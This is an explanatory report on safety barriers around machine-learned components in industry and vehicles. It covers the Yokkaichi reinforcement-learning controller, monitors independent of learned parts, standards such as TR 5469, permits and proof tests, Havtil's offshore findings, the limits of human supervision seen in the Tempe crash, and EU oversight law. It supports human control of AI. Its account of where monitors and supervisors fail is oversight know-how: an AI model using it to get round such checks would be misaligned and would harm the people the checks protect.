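Since 2022, a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, has had a learned controller supplied by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The business that operates the column belonged to JSR during the first trial and became ENEOS Materials in April 2022.

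Conventional automatic control could not handle the disturbances that rain, snow and temperature changes caused in the column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Yokogawa gave this task to a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that score higher.

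The program learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its commands with past and live plant data. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and, when they accepted one, entered it into the control system themselves. If the program's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy saving was unclear, the team retrained it.

Only then did the program move the valves directly. It ran for 35 days without a break, or 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that people basically only had to monitor it and that the product met its specification throughout. The existing safety functions stayed outside the learned controller:

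- Fixed rules limited the commands it could give.
- The control system's alarms and interlocks remained active.
- Emergency shut-off devices and fire protection worked alongside the control system.
- Operators could stop the program and return to conventional control.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". However, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators telephoned several times during the program's 35-day run to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A stop button protects people better if operators know they may press it without asking.

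After almost a year of testing, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, the companies adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. In 2026, Sakura reported that the controller had been in use for more than four years without a problem related to the model.

The evidence from the trial comes from the companies or from conference coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, and it does not include how often the limits or interlocks had to act. The record is also too short to establish safety by itself. Under the statistical rule that EASA applies to drones, 840 hours without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below one in 280 hours. Four years of continuous running without a failure would show that it is below about one in 11,700 hours. Both figures are far above the rate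 of one in a million hours required of a robot's protective stop. The trial is good evidence that a learned controller can save energy with conventional barriers in place, but it gives no reason to remove them.

### When the monitor has to recognise people

The tank, the column and the drone confined to a block of airspace are favourable cases because conventional instruments can measure the quantities that signal danger. Foam can mislead a level sensor, but engineers know about foam and can test for it. When the controller operates among pedestrians, the state x in the switching rule includes where people are and where they are heading. The rule remains valid, but a monitor that fails to detect a person applies it to the wrong state and allows an action it should have stopped.

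One way round this is to detect objects without identifying them, as the safety layer in Perception Simplex does. Its method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies:

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the laser sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, detection of a crouching person 0.8 metres high is certain only within 25 metres. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it must drive no faster than about 52 kilometres an hour to stop in that distance. For an object half a metre high, the guaranteed range falls to 10 metres and the speed limit to 30 kilometres an hour. The guarantee therefore becomes an operating limit that engineers can calculate. It does not cover a child who runs out from between parked cars, and like the yard truck's scanner, the monitor also stops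 for empty boxes.

The alternative is to give the monitor its own learned component. TR 5469 accepts this if the developers can justify how independent the monitor is from the component it checks. Different teams could build the two, using different sensors, training data and labelling rules. The monitor might also look for inputs unlike the training data, or use a smaller network to predict how far to trust the main one. However, a network's own confidence can be a poor guide because classifiers are often confident when wrong.

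A learned monitor needs assurance of its own, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby would combine barriers with some assurance of the learned parts. How much it needs depends on what other protection remains if it fails. On a public street, no conventional layer can recognise every danger, so some of the monitor's mistakes will affect people. The remaining protection comes from low speed and a restricted operational design domain.

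### Standards for learned components in safety functions

Most functional safety standards date from before machine learning. The final draft of TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), noted that the mature standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly prohibited it. The published report sets no requirements of its own. It offers a way of classifying each use, first by how close the learned component is to the safety function:

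| Usage level | Role of the learned component |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to decide automatically, as in some diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety-related system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated and controlled well enough to have no effect on it |

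The second scale classifies the technology. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing standards. Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough but additional methods can fill the gap. Class III covers AI for which no known methods can fill it. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. According to the report, there is no known adequate way to use Class III technology at levels A to C. At these levels, the report covers only components that stop learning before they enter service. Level D allows every class, including components that keep learning during operation.

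The learned controller on the tank belongs at level C, even though the trip is entirely separate. The report's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a controller that keeps pushing the tank level towards 92 per cent does that. To move it to level D, the designers would have to control its behaviour as well as keep the trip separate, for example with the narrow inlet plate and the conventional takeover at 85 per cent.

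A successor with actual requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will cover learned components within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Engineers are to use it with the existing standards. BSI adds that Part 1 will consider how security threats can affect safety. According to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

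The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is binding law and will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It allows machine-learned components to perform safety functions, but an independent body must take part in assessing any that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. The machine must also stay within its defined task and space of movement, and the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

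The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is open to dispute whether the term covers a network that no longer learns once the machine is on sale. The need for the special assessment also depends on what the learned component does. If a robot plans its path with a neural network but stops on a signal from a conventional laser scanner, the network performs no safety function and does not trigger the assessment. If a learned camera system gives the signal to stop, it performs a safety function, and the manufacturer has to decide whether it counts as self-evolving.

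## Permits, tests and other organisational barriers

Trip valves and laser scanners act automatically, but people rely on rules when they enter the protected space or maintain the devices. Under Sklet's test, a permit that keeps a machine stopped while people are near it is a barrier, while training the people who use the permit is a risk-influencing factor.

Inspections and tests can be either barriers or influencing factors. Sklet counts an inspection that reveals corrosion in a gas pipe as a barrier, because the discovery can stop the corrosion from causing a leak. He counts testing gas detectors as an influencing factor, because it affects only how well the detectors work. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if someone skips the activity once. The truck may hit a worker within a minute if nobody checks that the yard is empty, but its scanner will probably still work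 if nobody tests it this month.

### A maintenance crew enters the yard

Suppose two fitters need to replace a lamp beside one of the loading docks. The truck must stay still until they have left, and a lock-out ensures this by fastening its power switch in the off position.

1. *Request.* The fitters tell the supervisor where they will work, what they will do and for how long, and the supervisor writes this on a permit. This catches work that the person controlling the truck doesn't know about. It fails if the job grows, for example if the fitters notice a damaged cable at another dock and start on that too.
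2. *Stop.* The supervisor sends the truck to a bay beside the fence, applies its parking brake and cancels its remaining jobs. This catches a truck that is still halfway through a task. It is weak on its own, because the dispatch program can issue a new job a moment later.
3. *Isolation and lock-out.* Through a hatch in the fence, a fitter turns off the switch that connects the truck's drive to its power supply. Each fitter then puts a personal padlock on the switch and keeps the only key. This catches a start command from any source, including the learned component. It fails if the crew share one padlock, if a spare key exists, or if the switch cuts power to the computer but not to the drive. It also does nothing about a visiting lorry, so the supervisor has to lock the vehicle gate.
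4. *Confirmation.* The supervisor orders the truck to move, and it should stay still. This catches a faulty switch or a lock on the wrong one. The check is worthless if the truck would have refused anyway, say because a gate was open, so everything else must be ready for it to drive. The supervisor then cancels the order so that it is not still waiting when the power returns.
5. *Entry.* Each fitter takes a numbered tag from the board and goes in through the pedestrian gate, while the supervisor checks their names against the permit. This catches anyone who has no permission to enter. It fails if a third person follows them through the open gate without a tag.
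6. *Count out.* The fitters hang up their tags and remove their own padlocks. This catches a colleague who is still inside. It fails if one fitter returns both tags to save time, although the second padlock will still hold the switch off.
7. *Restart.* The supervisor looks over the whole yard, closes the permit and starts the truck at low speed. This catches a ladder left in the lane or a person who never had a tag. It can fail at a change of shift, when a new supervisor relies on the paper instead of looking.

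Most of these steps depend on somebody following a rule, but the padlock keeps working even if everyone forgets about it. A padlock would also have been suitable for the laser-guided forklift that restarted and crushed the worker who was clearing debris from it. However, accidents of this kind often happen during short jobs. If the procedure takes 15 minutes and wiping a dirty lens takes one, some crews will skip the procedure. A designer can remove much of the temptation by fitting a wiper or putting the lens where crews can clean it from outside the fence.

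An intelligent system can be allowed to veto a restart, but not to authorise one by deciding that the yard is clear. A camera system may well be good at spotting a forgotten ladder, but a person it misses is most exposed at the moment of restart.

### The Norwegian scheme

Norway's offshore industry has a vocabulary for taking such a procedure apart. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, set out the national regulator's three kinds of barrier element:

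| Element | Definition | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Equipment and systems | Power switch, padlocks, tag board |
| Operational | Actions that people have to perform | Locking the switch, trying to start the truck, counting tags |
| Organisational | People with defined roles and specific competence | The fitters, and a supervisor with authority to sign the permit |

"Organisational" is narrower here than in everyday use, where it would also cover the rule and the check. Hauge and Øien, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, object to the middle row. They argue that an action such as counting tags belongs with the functions because it is part of what the barrier has to do. They would reserve "operational element" for a written description that people need while doing the task, such as a checklist at the hatch. DNV GL, which advises on and certifies industrial safety, prefers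 to drop the organisational category and specify who does each task in the requirements for that task.

Under every version, the company has to name the task, the person and the equipment, so this disagreement matters less than Hauge and Øien's proposal to reserve the word "barrier" for measures that act after control has been lost. A permit that stops the truck before anything has gone wrong would then be a control measure, and a company could easily leave it out of its programme for checking barriers. Under Sklet's wider definition, the permit is a barrier and stays in the programme.

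### Proof tests and the Buncefield fire

A shut-off valve may stand open for years before anyone needs it, and a valve that has seized open looks the same as one that works. A proof test reveals these hidden failures by making the barrier act. It should exercise the whole chain from sensor to valve, because pressing a button on the logic unit shows that the valve closes but not that the sensor can detect a high level. Longer gaps between tests let failures stay hidden for longer, which raises the risk by an amount engineers can calculate. The IAEA's INSAG-10 treats periodic tests as necessary for both preventing and controlling accidents, and recommends that designers plan for them from the start.

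A badly designed test can also disable the barrier, as happened at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, before the explosion of 11 December 2005. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency, acting as the Competent Authority, published the official account, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials ended.

Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 since the previous evening. At 03:05 the level gauge stuck while the tank went on filling. Its three alarms all depended on the frozen reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it also failed to respond. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded just after six o'clock. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but it was early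 on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

The switch had a lever with which technicians could test it without filling the tank. The lever had three positions:

- *Raised.* This simulated a full tank and set off the alarm, which was the test.
- *Horizontal.* This was the normal working position.
- *Lowered.* This was a test position for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912 it served no purpose and disabled the switch.

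A padlock was meant to hold the switch's lever horizontal. The contractor's staff apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it in July 2004. The manufacturer had not told them what the padlock was for, and nobody at the depot knew either. After the periodic tests, technicians left the lever either lowered or free to drop.

In such a test, the alarm can sound every time the lever goes up, but this does not show whether the switch will still work after the technician has left. A proof test therefore needs a last step in which someone, preferably a second person, confirms that the barrier is back in its working state. A better solution is a design that does not depend on anyone being careful, such as the pin the manufacturer added after the fire to stop the lever from moving below the horizontal.

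Before the trials ended, the investigation board recommended fitting an automatic cut-off fully independent of the tank gauge, and operating, maintaining and proof-testing it to BS EN 61511, the British edition of the process industry's safety standard (Process Engineering, *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*). Tank 912 already had a cut-off separate from its gauge, so the maintenance and testing requirements address this failure more directly than the independence requirement does. According to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*, a later joint group set new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown in 2009.

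### Running with a barrier out of service

People sometimes disable a barrier on purpose, for example to test it or to get a plant through start-up. The main danger of such a bypass is that it stays in place after it is no longer needed. Hauge and Øien say operators should log and control every bypass, report safety-critical failures daily, and put compensating measures in place while a barrier is impaired. They also recommend a panel that displays the state of all the barriers, so that whoever approves the day's work can see which are disabled or impaired.

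In the yard, a dirty scanner might leave the truck stranded across the lane. The supervisor could have an override key, but the override should need a second signature, work only at walking pace and with everyone out of the yard, and expire after ten minutes. If the log shows twenty overrides in a month, the scanner is in the wrong place or needs a better cover, and the supervisors are getting used to driving without it.

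INSAG-10's rule that the remaining elements do not excuse a missing one applies here. All the elements should normally be available while a reactor is producing power, and an appropriate number at other times. Engineers added each barrier in case another one fails, so running without it removes that protection, even though the remaining barriers are enough on most days. On a strict reading, the truck with the dirty scanner stays where it is until someone has cleaned the lens. Moving it sooner is defensible only if a compensating measure does the scanner's job. Clearing everyone out of the yard comes close to that, but telling the supervisor to watch carefully does not.

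Buncefield's operators broke this rule repeatedly. By the first week of April 2004 they knew that the earlier switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank for almost three months until the replacement arrived. Tank 911, a very busy petrol tank, ran for at least nine months without a switch. The Competent Authority found that the unreliable gauge and the often inoperable switch each increased reliance on the other, but management never considered the two together.

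The gauge had stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the fire, but the fault records were so poor that managers had little chance of noticing. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the contractor, but they did not enter these failures in the defects log. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. External auditors had visited the site, but they checked only whether a safety system existed on paper, not whether anybody used it.

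### Retraining as a change

Replacing the switch in 2004 was also an uncontrolled change. According to the Competent Authority, a formal procedure would have made someone assess the new switch's advantages and disadvantages and ask what else had to change, such as the test instructions. This might have made them aware of the padlock.

Engineers are used to asking it about valves and software. Retraining a learned component can look more like routine upkeep, since the program, the cameras and the truck all stay the same. It is a larger change than it looks, because training adjusts weights that many behaviours share. A much simplified detector shows how this works. It gives each object a number u for how upright it is and a number m for how much it moves, and reports a person if the score reaches 1:

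score = a × u + b × m

At first both weights, a and b, are 1.0, and the truck keeps stopping for a lamp post. Retraining on images of lamp posts lowers a to 0.7 and leaves b at 1.0.

| Object | u | m | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp post | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00, false stop | 0.70, correctly ignored |
| Worker walking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.70, detected | 1.43, detected |
| Worker standing almost still | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.10, detected | 0.83, missed |

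The retrained detector no longer stops for the lamp post, but it now misses the worker who is standing almost still. A test with lamp posts and walking workers would show only the improvement. In a real network with millions of weights, nobody can find the lost ability by reading the weights. The severe form, in which new training wipes out much of what a network had learned, is called catastrophic forgetting.

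When programmers change a line of conventional code, they can usually trace which functions it affects and retest those. Retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour, so engineers should treat the retrained model as a new component. They should rerun all the old tests, including one for every mistake the truck has ever made, and compare the two versions scenario by scenario, because the average result can improve while the result for crouching workers gets worse. The old version's three thousand hours without an accident are not automatically evidence that the new version is safe.

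The approval should also cover the other barriers. A retrained controller that passes closer to people may still avoid them every time, but trigger the scanner far more often than the scanner's designers assumed. Someone outside the development team should sign the approval, because developers want their improvement used.

The new model can then return to service in stages. For the truck, these might be:

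1. *Replay.* Engineers run the model on recorded drives and examine every case in which it differs from the old one.
2. *Shadow running.* The new model receives live images on the truck but controls nothing, while the old one drives.
3. *Empty yard.* The new model drives at 5 kilometres an hour with nobody inside the fence and dummies in the lanes.
4. *Restricted service.* It works in the outer lane only, in dry daylight.
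5. *Full service.* Engineers restore the other conditions one at a time.

Each stage needs a minimum number of hours and a list of results that send the model back to an earlier stage, both fixed before the stage begins. Otherwise people under pressure will explain bad results away. The learned controller on the butadiene column in Yokkaichi also reached direct control in stages. Shadow running cannot show the effects of the new model's decisions, because the old model is still in control. If the new model would have turned earlier, the next image it receives still comes from the old model's path. The old model should also stay installed and tested, so that switching back takes minutes.

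### Havtil's findings on AI offshore

Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, is one of the few regulators that have published observations of how companies manage these matters for AI in practice. It supervises safety on offshore platforms and at related plants on land. Havtil distinguishes AI systems that affect safety indirectly, mostly by supporting decisions, from those directly connected to safety, such as emergency shutdown or gas detection. In Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, its head of process integrity, Torleif Husebø, says that most current uses affect safety indirectly, but that drilling optimisation programs are only a small step from a safety-critical role.

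*Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Havtil's interview with its principal engineer Elisabeth Lootz, reports 2025 findings that many developers come from other industries and know little about barrier principles, risk assessment or the requirements for qualifying new technology. Some do not understand the offshore setting they are designing for. Companies often assess each AI system without considering how it will work alongside other systems and crews, and they do not always involve their safety experts enough in development. Many also rely on a person to monitor the system and intervene, with too little regard for what people can do. Lootz describes a competitive climate in which companies worry about being left behind.

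She also points out that models can become less accurate as the world and the data change. A company therefore cannot avoid the risks of retraining simply by leaving a model alone.

At the time of the interview, nobody had developed criteria for reporting AI-related incidents. Companies had reported none to Havtil, Havtil had seen no systematic reporting within the companies, and nobody had investigated one. This lack of reports is not evidence of safety, because failures can go unrecorded. Buncefield's defects log did not include the gauge's 14 failures, and a stuck gauge is much easier to recognise than a poor recommendation from a model. A learned component that produces a wrong assessment triggers no fault code, and an operator who overrules it may regard that as ordinary work.

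Useful criteria would therefore have to describe events rather than faults. For the yard truck, a report might be compulsory whenever the scanner brakes for a person the learned component missed, the truck runs outside its operational design domain, or a new version of the model behaves worse than the old one in a known situation. These events are valuable to report because they can all happen without harm, so the company learns about the weakness while the other barriers are still holding.

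Havtil's evidence is limited because it comes from audits and meetings, and the interview does not include the number of companies involved or how many did well. Havtil is a regulator with regular access to the industry, so its view is still credible, especially on incident reports, where it is describing its own files.

On 21 May 2025 Havtil wrote to operators, rig owners and onshore plants. The letter, Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), creates no new duties. It explains that the existing regulations are neutral about technology and so already apply to AI:

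- *Barriers.* An AI system that forms part of a barrier must meet the same requirements for reliability, robustness and independence as anything else. Emergency shutdown, process safety, and fire and gas detection must still work independently of other systems if they contain AI.
- *Testing.* Companies must set criteria for development, testing and use that represent the real conditions, and the tests must cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation.
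- *Maintenance.* A maintenance programme must monitor the AI system's performance, and must prevent, find and correct its failure modes and biases throughout its life. The data need maintenance too.
- *Uncertainty.* Where knowledge of the effects is insufficient, companies must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty.

Independence is the hardest of these requirements for a learned component to meet, because companies must already show that one fault cannot disable several important barriers at once. The letter does not give the missing criteria for incident reports.

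Havtil followed this up in 2026, mainly through its supervision of automated drilling. It had audited the oil company Vår Energi's risk assessment and qualification of such operations in December 2025, and it issued an order on 5 February (Havtil, 2026). A week later, in *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a talk at a Havtil seminar on maintenance, Lootz (2026) referred companies back to the letter and said that AI can reduce risk if they understand and actively manage it.

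According to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning*, Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, extended a drilling control system called Novos to further facilities while its qualification remained at "ready for first use", the same level as at the original audit. Havtil called this a serious breach of the regulations and gave Equinor until 1 June 2026 to comply, asking it to show that Novos could meet the requirements before any more facilities adopted it. Drilling automation does not always use machine learning, but the same objection would apply to a retrained model that went straight from its first site to ten others.

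## Human supervisors as a barrier

Where no automatic barrier covers a failure, companies often rely on a person who watches the system and steps in. Such a supervisor is an active barrier in Sklet's sense and has to complete four steps: notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. The barrier works only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act < t_available

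The available time runs from the first sign a person could detect to the last moment at which the action would still prevent harm. If a chemical vessel will overheat 25 minutes after an alarm, and extra cooling takes 5 minutes to have an effect, the operator has 20 minutes. A driver may have only 2 seconds in which to start braking for a pedestrian. The times in this table are illustrative:

| Step | Plant alarm | Road hazard |
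|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 min | 0.7 s |
| Understand | 6 min | 0.6 s |
| Decide | 2 min | 0.4 s |
| Act | 3 min | 0.6 s |
| Total | 12 min | 2.3 s |
| Time available | 20 min | 2 s |

The driver is 0.3 seconds too late even without a distraction, while the plant operator has 8 minutes to spare. That is enough time for the operator to ring a colleague beside the vessel and check the reading, unless another alarm takes up the operator's first 9 minutes.

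Designers can often lengthen the available time more easily than they can speed up the person. For a vehicle moving at speed v towards someone at distance d, with a braking rate of a, the time left to start braking is:

t_available = (d − v² / 2a) / v

Suppose the yard truck's scanner has failed and a worker steps out 10 metres ahead. The supervisor has a stop button that brakes the truck at 5 metres per second squared. To stop the truck before it reaches the worker, the supervisor must press the button within 2.0 seconds if the truck is travelling at 15 kilometres an hour, or within 7.1 seconds at 5 kilometres an hour.

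### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured short interventions mainly in automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. A takeover time runs from the hazard or warning until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, so it covers all four steps but not the time the car then needs to stop.

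The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their position.

Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
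| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible warning, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and audible warnings come from five studies or fewer. The effects of urgency and handheld devices are better established, because they also appeared in comparisons across studies and in a statistical model fitted to all the data.

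An average is a poor basis for a safety limit. If nine drivers respond in 2 seconds and the tenth takes 8, the average is 2.6 seconds, but a 3-second limit is too short for one driver in ten. The published averages also exclude participants who never responded, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget. They summarise earlier reviews, including one in which less than 7 seconds was judged too short for a fully distracted driver and another in which 10 seconds seemed adequate.

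### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to a division of Uber, the ride-hailing company, that was developing self-driving technology. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

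| Seconds before impact | What the software detected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, assumed stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, assumed stationary | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
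| 0.2 | The same, with a collision still imminent | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not recognise that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

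The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour, with two forms of emergency braking unavailable. Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. The two companies were concerned that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. In a Volvo simulation that assumed perfect sensors, the automatic brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber's own software suppressed hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and after that it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent a collision entirely.

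The design therefore relied on the operator, but did not warn her when the suppression began. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, until about one second before impact. For 34 per cent of the time the car was moving during the trip, she was looking down at the console where she had put the phone.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The woman came into normal view 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car left a bend, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The formula for the truck gives 2.7 seconds, so the NTSB's figure looks cautious. The margin was still small compared with the average of 2.25 seconds for urgent takeovers, although Uber's rule that operators keep a foot above the brake pedal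 should have saved some time.

Uber had already removed other protection. About five months before the crash, it went from two people in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events, and could also have noticed a hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the preceding year, Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. It had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager.

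By the time Uber resumed road testing that December, it had restored the second operator and installed a camera system that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It had also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay enabled.

### Why attention fades

According to the NTSB, the operator's distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, monitoring a system too loosely because it seldom fails. The agency cites research that found such complacency in industrial simulations, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

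In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers performed parts of a flight simulation by hand while an automatic system checked for faults. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had been consistently reliable were much worse at catching the faults it missed than those whose automation had varied in reliability. People caught the faults well when monitoring was their only task, so the effect depends partly on what else the supervisor has to do.

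Improving a learned component can weaken the human barrier behind it, because the supervisor sees fewer failures and has less reason to expect one. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times under automatic control. Telling her to pay attention would not have changed that experience. An automatic check on where she was looking might have helped, but it would not have alerted her that the software's interpretation of the road was wrong.

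Havtil found in 2025 that many offshore companies still depend on this kind of constant attention. Lootz points out that people have a limited ability to monitor automation without losing track of the situation, and that their ability to intervene declines over time. She adds that many digital projects do not deal adequately with overtrust. These observations agree with the experiments, but they do not measure how often supervisors miss a failure.

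### Errors that look correct

Extra time doesn't help an operator who sees nothing wrong. Adelard's route map warns that designers cannot assume an operator will intervene when an AI output is plausible but wrong. Suppose a learned program estimates the temperature inside a vessel as 180 °C when it is really 210 °C. If 180 °C is an ordinary reading, even an alert operator with 20 minutes to respond has no reason to act. A separate thermometer could reveal the error if the program doesn't also use its reading.

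DNV described a similar problem in a 2024 review for the Norwegian regulator. As Havtil's *AI on the fast track* explains, a machine-learning program may not raise an alarm in conditions that were absent from its training. People then have to detect the problem from whatever other information they have. The review adds that users find a system harder to understand and monitor as it becomes more capable and complex. It recommends detecting unsafe conditions independently of the AI, and automatically where possible.

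Independent evidence helps only if the supervisor is willing to change their mind. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737 near Kegworth, England, in January 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier models, in which cabin air came through equipment on the right engine, so they blamed that engine and shut it down. Several instruments correctly showed that the left engine was at fault, and passengers and cabin crew also knew this, but the pilots kept to their explanation. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

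The pilots had noticed the emergency and acted on it, so the failure was in the second step, understanding. A display that showed the conflicting instrument readings beside the shutdown control might have corrected this where a louder alarm would not, because the pilots would have seen the evidence just before acting.

### Where supervision helps

People are still useful supervisors because they fail in different ways from learned components. Uber's software could not predict that someone would cross the road outside a marked crossing, but the operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and had trained for them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people also combine sight with smell, sound, touch and vibration, and can learn during an event. For example, a plant worker may smell a leak that no sensor covers.

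Bloomfield and Rushby say that people and AI may each be poor judges of the other's behaviour because they build different pictures of the world. A supervisor is therefore likely to do better when asked about the situation ("is anyone in the lane?") than about the machine ("is the software behaving normally?").

Supervision is strongest when the system must wait for a decision. Adelard accepts that human supervision can reduce risk by restricting the AI's authority or cross-checking its output. An engineer can take a day to review a maintenance plan, and operators of the butadiene column in Yokkaichi approved the learned controller's recommendations one at a time before it was allowed to move the valves. If a reviewer is called away, the system waits, whereas a car under automated control keeps moving when its driver stops paying attention.

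Approval is worth little if the reviewer accepts everything. A company can test for this by adding known errors to the work being reviewed. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the company has some evidence of how well the barrier works, and can look at what the six missed errors had in common. It can also ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the system's. That takes longer, so it suits reviewing a maintenance plan better than responding to an alarm.

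### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of some critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the person in charge to:

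- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

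These duties cover the four steps, but the article sets no minimum time for them. A stop button on a car would satisfy the last duty even if the driver had only 2 seconds to use it. The word "effectively" gives regulators grounds to object, and a provider could answer with measured response times for the people who will supervise the system.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws that the Act lists.

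### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who cannot prevent a failure may still be held responsible for it. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes this danger in medicine. A liability sink is a person who is held legally responsible for a decision even when the AI that influenced it was flawed. A 2025 White Paper announced by the University of York repeats the warning, drawing on a study of how six AI decision-support tools affected clinicians.

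*AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of findings by a UK national commission in September 2026, reports that human oversight must remain. It also reports significant uncertainty about how liability is divided among healthcare providers, developers and regulators. Keeping a clinician in charge before that question is settled could leave the clinician with most of the risk.

The Tempe crash is a less clear-cut example, because the operator broke a rule and could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But only Uber could have restored the second operator, switched Volvo's automatic braking back on during automated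 driving, or made the software retain the victim's earlier positions, and it made these changes after the crash.

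## Isolation, restricted access and pauses for AI agents

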